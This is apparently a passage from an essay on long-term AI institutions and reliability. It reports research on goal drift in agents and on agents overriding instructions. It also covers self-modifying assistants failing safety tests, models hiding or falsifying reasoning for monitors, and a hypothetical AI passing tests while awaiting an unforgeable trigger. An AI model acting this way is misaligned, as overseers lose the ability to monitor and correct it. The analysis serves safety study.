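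*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so better models won't necessarily be more independent.

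A majority vote can do worse than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. Some of the shortfall presumably comes from including weaker models, but the models also tended to make the same mistakes. When they got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

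In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested gave wrong answers to the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics questions, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. That share was more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, which suggests that testing safeguards two at a time can badly underestimate how often they all fail together. However, the estimate rests on only 17 questions, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a mistake by every model.

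Using models from different developers seems an obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much it can achieve. If two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Judgements read from the models' internal activations had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If two checkers each miss 1% of false claims, both would miss 0.37% of them at the first correlation and 0.27% at the second, compared with 0.01% if the checkers were independent. Correlation matters more as checkers become more accurate, because joint misses due to chance shrink much faster than those due to correlation.

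Mixing models helped more when the task was writing code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among three programs from different models achieved 43% of the gain in reliability that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

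Human checkers may add more diversity than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, all now superseded. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, based on other research. An institution that wanted independent checks could also train its AI systems to fail in different ways, which developers today have little commercial reason to do.

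### When agents rely on one another

The voting formula also assumes that each part is as reliable in a group as it was alone, but agents may check less carefully when they know others are involved.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents (a manager and eight programmers) that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could meet both the researchers' target for catching cases and their limit on average cost, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower cost.

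With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two less capable models and 5 points or less for two others. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. An operator therefore can't use a model's results on one task to predict how a team will behave on another.

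Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem if they noticed it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the gap on the news task less well. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

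The experiment doesn't directly test redundancy, because the agents divided a job rather than acting as duplicate safeguards. All five models also came from one company. But an institution that added AI overseers without making anyone responsible for the whole system could still end up with less checking than before.

### Settlements as spare copies

Settlements on different continents or planets are a civilization's equivalent of separate storage sites. Parfit's argument about living on more than one planet relied on this kind of redundancy.

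Suppose there are three settlements, each with a 1% chance of destruction per century, and the survivors always resettle a lost one before the century ends. If the disasters are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same century is one in a million, and civilization has a 99% chance of lasting a million years. Without resettlement, the last settlement would be lost after about 18,000 years on average, and civilization would need to start with around 10⁴⁴ settlements to have a 90% chance that at least one lasted a million years.

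It is just as important that the settlements fail independently. If one disaster in 100 spread to every settlement, the chance of lasting a million years would be at most 37%, however many settlements there were. Three settlements would have a 90% chance of lasting that long only if no more than about one disaster in 1,000 spread to all of them.

Distance between settlements makes some of their risks independent. A volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact on Earth could harm settlements on different continents if dust blocked the Sun, but it would do no direct harm to a self-sufficient settlement on Mars. Distance is less useful against infectious diseases, wars, computer viruses and hostile AI, because these can spread between settlements. Settlements can also share a weakness without any contact, for example if they all run the same flawed software.

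A single authority over all the settlements might prevent wars between them, but it would also make them more likely to fail together. Forethought's paper names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need, because some cyberattacks might cause worldwide trouble only if power were centralized.

Repair also makes settlements less independent, because the ships, people and messages needed to resettle a lost colony can carry a disease or a hostile program. A voyage of several months might give travellers time to notice an infection, but software can cross the solar system in hours. AI and engineered pandemics, the largest dangers on Ord's list, can both spread between settlements. Extra settlements would protect best against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of his estimate of total risk.

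## Changing goals, rebellion and outside shocks

Error correction can keep a record of an institution's goals intact for a billion years, but the AI systems that act on the record also have to learn about a changing world, and what they learn can change their goals. The institution could end up pursuing something its founders would have rejected, even if its computers stored every bit and ran every program correctly.

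### How goals change without copying errors

The problem would be small if an AI system kept its goals in a separate file that learning never altered, because the institution would only have to protect the file. People don't seem to store their values separately like this. In Forethought's lock-in paper, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe human values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, and note that they shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. AI systems need not age or go hungry, but if their goals are mixed in with the rest of what they know, new experiences might occasionally shift them.

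The meaning of a goal can also change. A body founded in 1930 to ban weapons of mass destruction would later have had to decide whether the ban covered engineered viruses and computer programs. An institution set up to protect humans might have to decide whether an emulated brain counts as human. The founders' instructions might not settle such questions, and the founders might have disagreed about them.

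A system has to learn about an unfamiliar case before judging it, so the institution needs a way to tell a sensible response to new facts from a change of goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest some warning signs. The informed system might openly contradict the original goals, reach a conclusion that a less informed copy would reject after hearing a fair summary, or give a verdict that depends on the order in which it heard the arguments.

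### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to reset systems to an original, well-tested version. Suppose each day of work gives a system a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing its goals. After 30 years without a reset, about two in three systems would have changed goals. If systems were reset every night, about 1 in 10,000 would have changed goals by the end of any given day.

But a reset also erases experience, so a restored system has to relearn whatever its job requires. If some fact or argument reliably changes the system's goals, it will also change the goals of every fresh copy that learns it. For jobs that need long experience, the institution could have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones. The supervisors might catch a catastrophic action even if they couldn't judge every decision. Frequent resets could also be seriously morally wrong if AI systems have interests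 of their own, a question the paper leaves open.

For important decisions, the institution could start several original copies, present the evidence to each in a different way, and have them debate or vote. This takes more time and computing power, which could matter in an emergency. Like voting among programs, this method filters out random changes but not changes that most copies share.

The institution could also avoid anything that might cause drift. If its AI systems kept disagreeing about an argument, the institution could stop them from considering it and settle for a safe but inferior choice. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and all technological and social change, but then it might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

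An institution that had stopped learning would also be less able to meet new threats. Suppose it faces ten unfamiliar dangers in a million years and has a 10% chance of failing to deal with each. Its chance of surviving them all is 35%. If a learning institution had only a 1% chance of failing each time, its chance of surviving them all would be 90%, before counting the risk that its goals change. Learning would then be safer unless the chance of a fatal change of goals over the whole million years exceeded about 61%. But stopping could easily turn out to be safer, because a society without new technology would create fewer new dangers for itself.

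Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They allow for one important exception, which is that careful moral reflection might lead to similar conclusions from many different starting points. If so, an institution that kept reflecting could not hold on to just any goal. Whether that would be good for human survival depends on the conclusions it reached.

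### What current AI systems do

Experiments on goal drift are short, but they have begun to separate several ways it happens. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In one version, the models had to maximize profit but were sent emails and news articles meant to make them reduce carbon emissions instead. When the instructions merely stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1. More emphatic instructions reduced the drift considerably. In the hardest setting, the best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), but all four models drifted to some degree.

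Newer models did much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except the older GPT-4o-mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini, along with the record of its drift. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. This is a risk for any institution that relies on resets, because a restored system that reads its predecessor's records might pick up its mistakes.

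Values learned in training can also override an instruction. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and repeated each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the agents had instructions to skip a security check to save time, but the code contained comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. The other two models rarely did. Most people would prefer the secure version, but a dominant institution might not be able to rely on a system that gradually puts its own values ahead of the institution's orders.

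Recent agents seem to keep their goals well on long tasks without such pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build browser games from written specifications, which typically took several hours and around 1,000 model calls. An AI reviewer judged that 96–100% of the sampled actions served the task (100% for GPT-6 Astra), with no decline late in the runs.

On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91% towards the end, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal. An overseer who treated every departure from the plan as drift would have raised many false alarms. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that no standard test yet distinguishes acceptable adaptation from drift.

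The results are worse for agents that keep learning as they work. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) let personal assistants rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks. The assistants' completion rate on later tasks rose from 36% to 47%, but they failed 316 of 720 safety tests. Identical assistants that could not change themselves failed none. One assistant wrote a tool that concealed private details only when the user asked.

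The researchers searched for cases in which only the learning assistant failed, so the contrast of 316 to zero exaggerates the effect. Across all the test versions, the learning assistants failed 32% of the time and the fixed ones 24%. That comparison is fairer, though it still comes from a search for failures. A monitor that read one model's written reasoning caught 56 of 79 harmful responses. It caught only 55% of those caused by changes to tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool.

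Such changes may not correct themselves. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that agents that had learned only from harmless tasks became easier to misuse, and none returned to its original level of safety. In longer runs, safety was still declining after more than 800 steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that accumulated memories could also change an agent's behaviour abruptly after a particular incident.

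Sudden breakdowns are hard to predict from an average drift rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey also warns that when an agent compresses its memory, it can lose the rules it was supposed to follow.

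### Near-term doubts and mature technology

Some people who build the most advanced models doubt that anyone can control them yet. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and the models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them, which would defeat a monitor like the one in SEABench.

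Insiders disagreed about whether the problem can be fixed, and some wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The sources are anonymous, and they are mainly concerned with controlling models now, not with goals changing over centuries. But a company must be able to contain its own model before it can build an institution around it. The lock-in argument also assumes that AI testers are at least as capable as the systems they test. Developers get further from meeting that condition when they keep building models more capable than any trusted tester.

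None of this settles what mature technology could do. Developers today compete to make agents more capable, while a dominant institution could use slower, human-level systems that it had spent decades learning to understand. The improvement on the stock-trading test within a year suggests that better training can reduce some kinds of drift. But the required standard is very high, since under the earlier relapse model the institution must not lose its goals more than about once in 3.2 million years.

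### Overthrow

Governments have often fallen to foreign armies or to their own soldiers. A worldwide institution would face no foreign army, and if loyal AI systems ran its military, power plants and factories, no group of people could bring it down by refusing to work. Opponents would have to attack it, and Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could watch them closely enough to prevent that.

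The authors estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI system watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. The argument for complete surveillance depends on computing becoming much cheaper, as it has in past decades, but the authors think far less surveillance would probably be enough. Watching other AI systems could be harder than watching people, because a weaker system might not understand what a stronger one was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

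Deliberate attacks also undermine the calculations behind redundancy. Five storage sites with daily replacement are safe only if their losses are independent, and an attacker could destroy all five on the same day. More copies might make this harder, but the attacker would look for something they all share, such as a software flaw or the system that replaces lost sites.

If there were one serious attempt to overthrow the institution each century, each attempt could have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without exceeding the risk budget for a million-year future. The institution could learn from failed attempts and make later ones harder, but its opponents could also learn from them, or wait until they found a weakness to exploit.

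The most dangerous opponent might be one of the institution's own AI systems. If its goals had changed, it could behave well in every test and wait for a signal that no tester could imitate. For example, it might wait until it saw the two prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers couldn't include them in a simulation if nobody knew how to find them. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising a system whenever it meets an input of this kind, and examining its internal computations for hidden intentions. They think an institution willing to pay for a high degree of transparency could probably achieve it, but that it is uncertain whether this is achievable for AI in general.

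### Is a single authority inherently fragile?

Some critics think a singleton would collapse even without being attacked. In *God Hates Singletons*, a Palladium essay, Wolf Tivy argues that successful value systems undermine themselves by changing the world in which their concepts made sense. He thinks liberty in America, for example, was a clearer idea in the eighteenth century than it is now. He also argues that any political order rests on a simplified picture of reality and eventually has to give up some of its commitments to adapt.

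Tivy also expects internal conflict. Armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities have competing practical interests even when they agree on ultimate values. An outside threat can make them cooperate, but a singleton has no outside rivals, so its parts would compete for independence and sometimes go to war. War would destroy any values that didn't help a faction win.

Finally, Tivy takes mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and the halting problem as a sign that stable, unified agency may be impossible. These results limit what a formal system can establish about itself. Yudkowsky worked for two decades at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on AI designs that could be proved stable, but the institute did not find one.

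The mathematical argument is the weakest of the three. The halting problem means no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. This limit doesn't prevent engineers from checking a particular program or designing one that is easy to check. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, a civilization needs a very low failure rate, but it doesn't need proof that failure is impossible.

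The prediction of civil war relies on a comparison with human organizations, whose members want money, status and survival for themselves. AI systems that truly shared one goal would have no reason to fight over a budget, although they might disagree about how to achieve the goal. Finnveden and colleagues propose that a central body decide what the goal requires, so that distant branches don't interpret it differently. They acknowledge that this creates a single point of failure, and suggest using several separate interpreters who resolve their differences before anyone acts. This would help only if the interpreters don't all make the same mistake.

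The best reply to Palladium's point about changing concepts is that a safe civilization has to keep only a few things fixed. It could prevent mass killing and protect its own safeguards while leaving the rest of politics, culture and morality free to change. This makes the task smaller, but people would still have to decide what counts as a weapon or a person as technology changed. They might miss a new danger if they kept the old definitions, but repeated revisions could gradually remove the protection.

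### Aliens, energy and unfamiliar physics

An alien civilization could be at least as powerful as a dominant institution on Earth when the two first met. Finnveden and colleagues cite a model in which humanity will probably not see another civilization for billions of years, even on assumptions favourable to alien life. If the average wait is one billion years and the chance is constant, the chance of an encounter in the next million years is about 0.1%. Shulman's estimate of one in a million per century gives a chance of about 1% over the same period. Either probability would fit within the risk budget for a million-year future, but over a billion years an encounter would be more likely than not.

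The result of an encounter between civilizations would depend on whether advanced technology favours attack or defence. If no one could conquer occupied territory, each civilization might remain stable within its own borders. If attack were easier, an institution that had protected its goals by halting technological development would be vulnerable. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, so an institution that controlled those galaxies would no longer encounter other civilizations.

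The finite supply of usable energy ultimately limits how long an institution can last. By the second law of thermodynamics, every process that does useful work uses up some of the energy available for future work. An institution could ration its energy, but making copies of itself would not help, because they would all draw on the same supply. This limit is much too distant to matter over the next million years.

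Unfamiliar physics is harder to assess. One possibility is a "Big Rip", in which space expands so fast that it tears everything apart. The lock-in paper cites no known event on that scale that standard cosmology predicts, but notes that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so as a very rough guide, the T/(T + t) rule gives it a 99.99% chance of going another million years without a first event of this kind, but only about a 1% chance of going another trillion.

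## Why very low failure rates cannot be shown by testing

A civilization that hoped to last a million years would need safeguards that almost never fail, and would want to know in advance whether they were good enough. Aviation engineers have worked on an easier version of this problem for decades and found that testing can't solve it.

### The aviation target

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, covers system failures that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Each such failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning a chance of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

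The figure of one failure per billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused 10% of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking that total directly was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic ways to fail and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The FAA still uses the number, but manufacturers must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculation that a failure is very unlikely doesn't count if experience shows that it can happen.

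This target would be far too lenient for a civilization. A system running continuously at one failure per billion hours has about a 0.09% chance of failing in a century and lasts about 114,000 years on average. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 6,400, and a 90% chance would require a failure rate about 80 times lower. The target also applies to each kind of failure separately, so a system with 100 catastrophic ways to fail, each exactly at the limit, would have an 8.4% chance of failing in a century.

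### The rule of three

If a system has a constant failure rate h, its chance of running for a time T without failing is exp(−hT). This equals 5% when hT is the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3. After a failure-free run of length

T = 3/h,

statisticians therefore say they have 95% confidence that the rate is below h, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a run. For 99% confidence, the run has to be 4.6/h. If the system fails once during the test, 95% confidence requires about 4.7/h in total.

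| Claim | Failure-free time needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Less than one failure per 10,000 hours | 3.4 years |
| Less than one per 10 million hours | 3,400 years |
| Less than one per billion hours | 340,000 years |
| A 90% chance of lasting a million years | 28 million years |

As with the bounds on natural extinction, 95% confidence in this sense is not a 95% probability that the rate is low.

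Testing many copies of a system at once saves time, but there is only one human civilization to test. Even for engineered systems, Butler and Finelli point out that engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system, while building up three billion hours of operation in 34 years would take ten thousand.

The rule also assumes that future conditions will match those in the test. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) describes a developer who assured safety assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No number of failure-free hours without a jammer would have revealed the problem. A civilization that keeps inventing things keeps changing its own conditions, so even 28 million years of survival would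 not show that it was safe from a new weapon.

### Debugging and duplication

Software fails when some input reaches a fault already in the program, so engineers can fix the fault and expect fewer failures afterwards. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends the curve to predict how reliable the program will become. Engineers might hope to use such a model to show that the failure rate is very low without testing for it directly.

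In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on six programs. In the first, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. They then asked how long it would take to reach aviation standards, which they took to be at most a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, that allows one failure in 360 trillion inputs. According to the fitted curve, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

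Slow systems are easier to test. If a program receives one input a day in normal use and testers can run ten a second, they can expect to see a one-in-a-billion failure within about 1.3 years. Flight control software already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little room to speed it up. Nobody can run a civilization faster than real time.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging has diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and the ones that remain are harder to find and improve reliability less when removed. For one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults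 each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

Another shortcut, testing several versions of a program separately and multiplying their failure rates, works only if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can fail together, and Butler and Finelli add that no practical test could rule this out for a particular set of programs. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures is one in ten million hours, there is more than a 90% chance that a century of testing would reveal none. The testers would probably conclude that the versions were independent, and would underestimate the rate of joint failures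 by a factor of about 300.

A more complex model could allow for joint failures, but someone would have to check that it was accurate at failure rates too low to measure. Experiments at higher rates can show that a model is wrong, but they can't show that it stays accurate at much lower rates.

### Achieving a rate and demonstrating it

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian probability, which combines test results with what someone believed beforehand. An observer who starts with almost no information has to use something like the T/(T + t) rule, and so needs to see a billion failure-free hours before concluding that a system has even odds of lasting another billion. Stronger prior beliefs shorten the test, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer watches a program run for 1,000 hours and concludes that it has an even chance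 of lasting a million more. The observer must already have believed, before the test, that the program had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

A good record with earlier products doesn't justify enough confidence either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, its chance of failing next time is still 1 in 12, even if the new product is of exactly the same kind as the old ones.

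Engineers might achieve a very low failure rate even though testing could not show it. Littlewood and Strigini say that in that case "we would not know of our achievement" until the product had been in use for a very long time. Airliners are much safer than testing alone could show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculates that if critical systems were only as reliable as testing can show, there could be 500,000 fatal crashes a year, compared with about 40 airliner accidents from all causes. Similarly, the fact that no one has shown existential risk to be below 1 in 100,000 per century is not evidence that it is higher. But anyone who wants to rely on the risk being that low needs a reason other than testing to believe it.

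In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid after about 20 years. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more tests, but they then had to worry whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the answers was right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times less often than the standard set for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier.

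They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on how low a failure rate anyone could demonstrate. The limit depends on the evidence and the system, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system are very different from a national air traffic network. If they rewrote the paper, they would say more about how confident people can be in a claim and about the chance that a system has no faults.

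### Fixing faults before they cause a disaster

Bishop argues that safe systems may not need extremely reliable software, because most failures don't cause accidents and engineers can fix a fault once it has shown itself. Suppose engineers have a probability f of fixing a fault after each failure. It will then cause 1/f failures on average before they succeed. If each failure has a probability a of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents from N faults is at most

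N × a/f.

In his aviation example, a fleet has one dangerous fault, engineers have a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure, and one failure in 1,000 causes an accident. The fault causes an average of ten failures and 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. If the airlines ground the fleet during each repair attempt, these averages don't depend on the failure rate, so nobody has to measure it. If the aircraft keep flying during each three-month attempt, the expected number of accidents roughly doubles to 0.021. If the fleet flies for five years, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 if nobody ever fixed the fault.

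Bishop's argument replaces an unmeasurable failure rate with an estimate of the number of dangerous faults, which is also hard to check. He assumes that repairs don't create new faults and acknowledges that the first passengers might face a higher risk than later ones. He calls the approach potentially controversial because regulators would have to accept a low average risk over a system's lifetime instead of a low risk from the start.

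Civilizations also learn from failures they survive, such as a laboratory leak that infects only a few people. But with Bishop's numbers, each fault carries about a 1% chance of disaster, so roughly ten faults would use up the risk budget for a million years. A civilization that invented even one dangerous technology every thousand years would have a thousand such faults in that time. Learning from failure also doesn't help against a danger that is fatal the first time.

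### The probability of perfection

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, discusses Littlewood's idea, introduced in 2000, that engineers should estimate the probability that software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. When they check software for mistakes, they are gathering evidence that it has none. The chance of any failure can't be greater than the chance that the software is imperfect.

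Uncertainty about whether a system is perfect doesn't compound over time, because it is uncertainty about a fixed fact. A system with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of never failing. So if a civilization had good grounds to be more than 90% confident that its safeguards would never fail, it would not need to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per century.

Littlewood and Rushby also found a case where engineers can safely multiply two small probabilities. Suppose a complex main system fails once in 10,000 demands, which is about as low as testing can show, and a much simpler backup has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. Even if an imperfect backup always fails when the main system does, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100 million. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time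 Systems*, contrast this with multiplying two failure rates, which doesn't work because an input that makes one system fail may be hard for the other as well. The backup either has a fault or doesn't before any input arrives, so its perfection can't depend on which inputs make the main system fail.

Over a million demands, the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, because the two systems can fail together only if the backup is imperfect. Compounding a risk of 1 in 100 million per demand would overstate that chance as 1%.

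Someone still has to estimate the two probabilities, and Burns and Littlewood warn that an expert's estimates may not be independent even when the events are, since one misunderstanding could make both too optimistic. The backup also has to be simple enough for people to believe it is nearly perfect. A reactor's backup can be simple because it only has to shut the reactor down, but a civilization has no obvious "off" state in which it would be safe.

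### Inference from past safe operation

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use a safe record without assuming more than they know. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance that the software is perfect. The method then considers every full set of beliefs consistent with those stated and uses the one that makes the software look worst.

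If the software isn't perfect, a very high failure rate would already have shown itself, and a very low one would do little harm in the near future. The worst case lies in between, and depends on how far ahead the assessor is looking. After a failure-free record of any length, the lowest possible chance of avoiding failure in the next period is:

| Length of the next period | Starting from a 90% chance of perfection | T/(T + t) rule |
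|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the record | 99.6% | 91% |
| The same as the record | 97.4% | 50% |
| Ten times the record | 92.7% | 9% |
| Forever | 90% | 0% |

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this pattern to aircraft. It notes that flight tests might cover only about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. But regulators initially need only enough confidence for six months of flights by a small fleet, not for the aircraft's whole service life. If those months go well, the record supports another six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method for introducing self-driving cars in stages.

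A civilization could also become more confident in its safeguards over time, but if it starts out 90% sure that they are perfect, it can still guarantee only about a 90% chance of lasting a million years.

The method also assumes that tests are independent, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from this assumption can change the results substantially. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when the tests may be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually *reduce* an assessor's confidence that the failure rate is low, unless the assessor thinks the software might be perfect.

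Evidence from old conditions also has limited value in new ones. In a self-driving car example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), confidence that the software is reliable enough starts at 80% and rises to 84% after 200 safe tests in a new setting. Adding 1,000 safe tests from an earlier setting raises it to about 90%, but further safe tests from that earlier setting hardly increase it.

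### Machine-checked proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including ones that no tester would think of. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification of what a program should do, and a computer checks a proof that the program does it. Such a proof is some of the strongest evidence available that a program is perfect. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. By 2026, AI had made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce, so engineers could use them on far more software.

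But a proof shows only that the program meets its specification. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. Even when engineers understand what they want, they may state it incorrectly in mathematical language, or leave a gap between the version they analyse and the code and hardware that run. Rushby considers errors in the proof-checking program a much smaller concern, and knew of no case in which one had let a false result into wider use. For a backup system that may have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, he suggests allowing only 1 in 100,000 for errors in the checker and most of the rest for mistakes in the specification and gaps in the analysis.

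Making proofs easier to produce can help with the specification too. Rushby recommends testing a specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it and looking for counterexamples to statements that shouldn't. AI makes it practical to try many more of these, though people still have to decide which statements should follow. Little data exists on how well proof works in practice. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

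Engineers could specify some important parts of a long-lived institution and prove that those parts meet their specifications. For example, they could prove that a program that compares copies of the institution's records and repairs damaged ones always restores the majority version. But they could not prove in the same way that the institution will prevent every existential catastrophe, because nobody can fully specify what would count as one or list everything that might cause one.

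## How long-lived engineered systems have done against their safety estimates

When engineers can't show a very low failure rate by testing, they often calculate the rate instead. In probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of failures that could end in an accident, estimate how likely each step is, and combine the results. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle have run long enough for people to compare the calculations with what happened.

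### Nuclear reactors

The Rasmussen report of 1975, the first large assessment of its kind, put the chance of a core melt in an American power reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts worldwide in 14,766 reactor-years (years of operation summed over all reactors) up to the end of 2011, or about 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year. Their 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 13,500, which excludes the 1975 figure.

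The observed rate depends on what counts as an accident. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) adds Three Mile Island, and Rose and Sweeting also include a 1967 accident in Scotland. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) leaves out the Scottish accident but includes three partial meltdowns in France and East Germany. It also counts Fukushima as three accidents because three reactors melted. *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* (Visualizing Energy) includes any damage to a reactor core and counts Fukushima as one event.

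| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 2 | over 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Visualizing Energy | 10 | over 19,000 | 1 in 1,900 |

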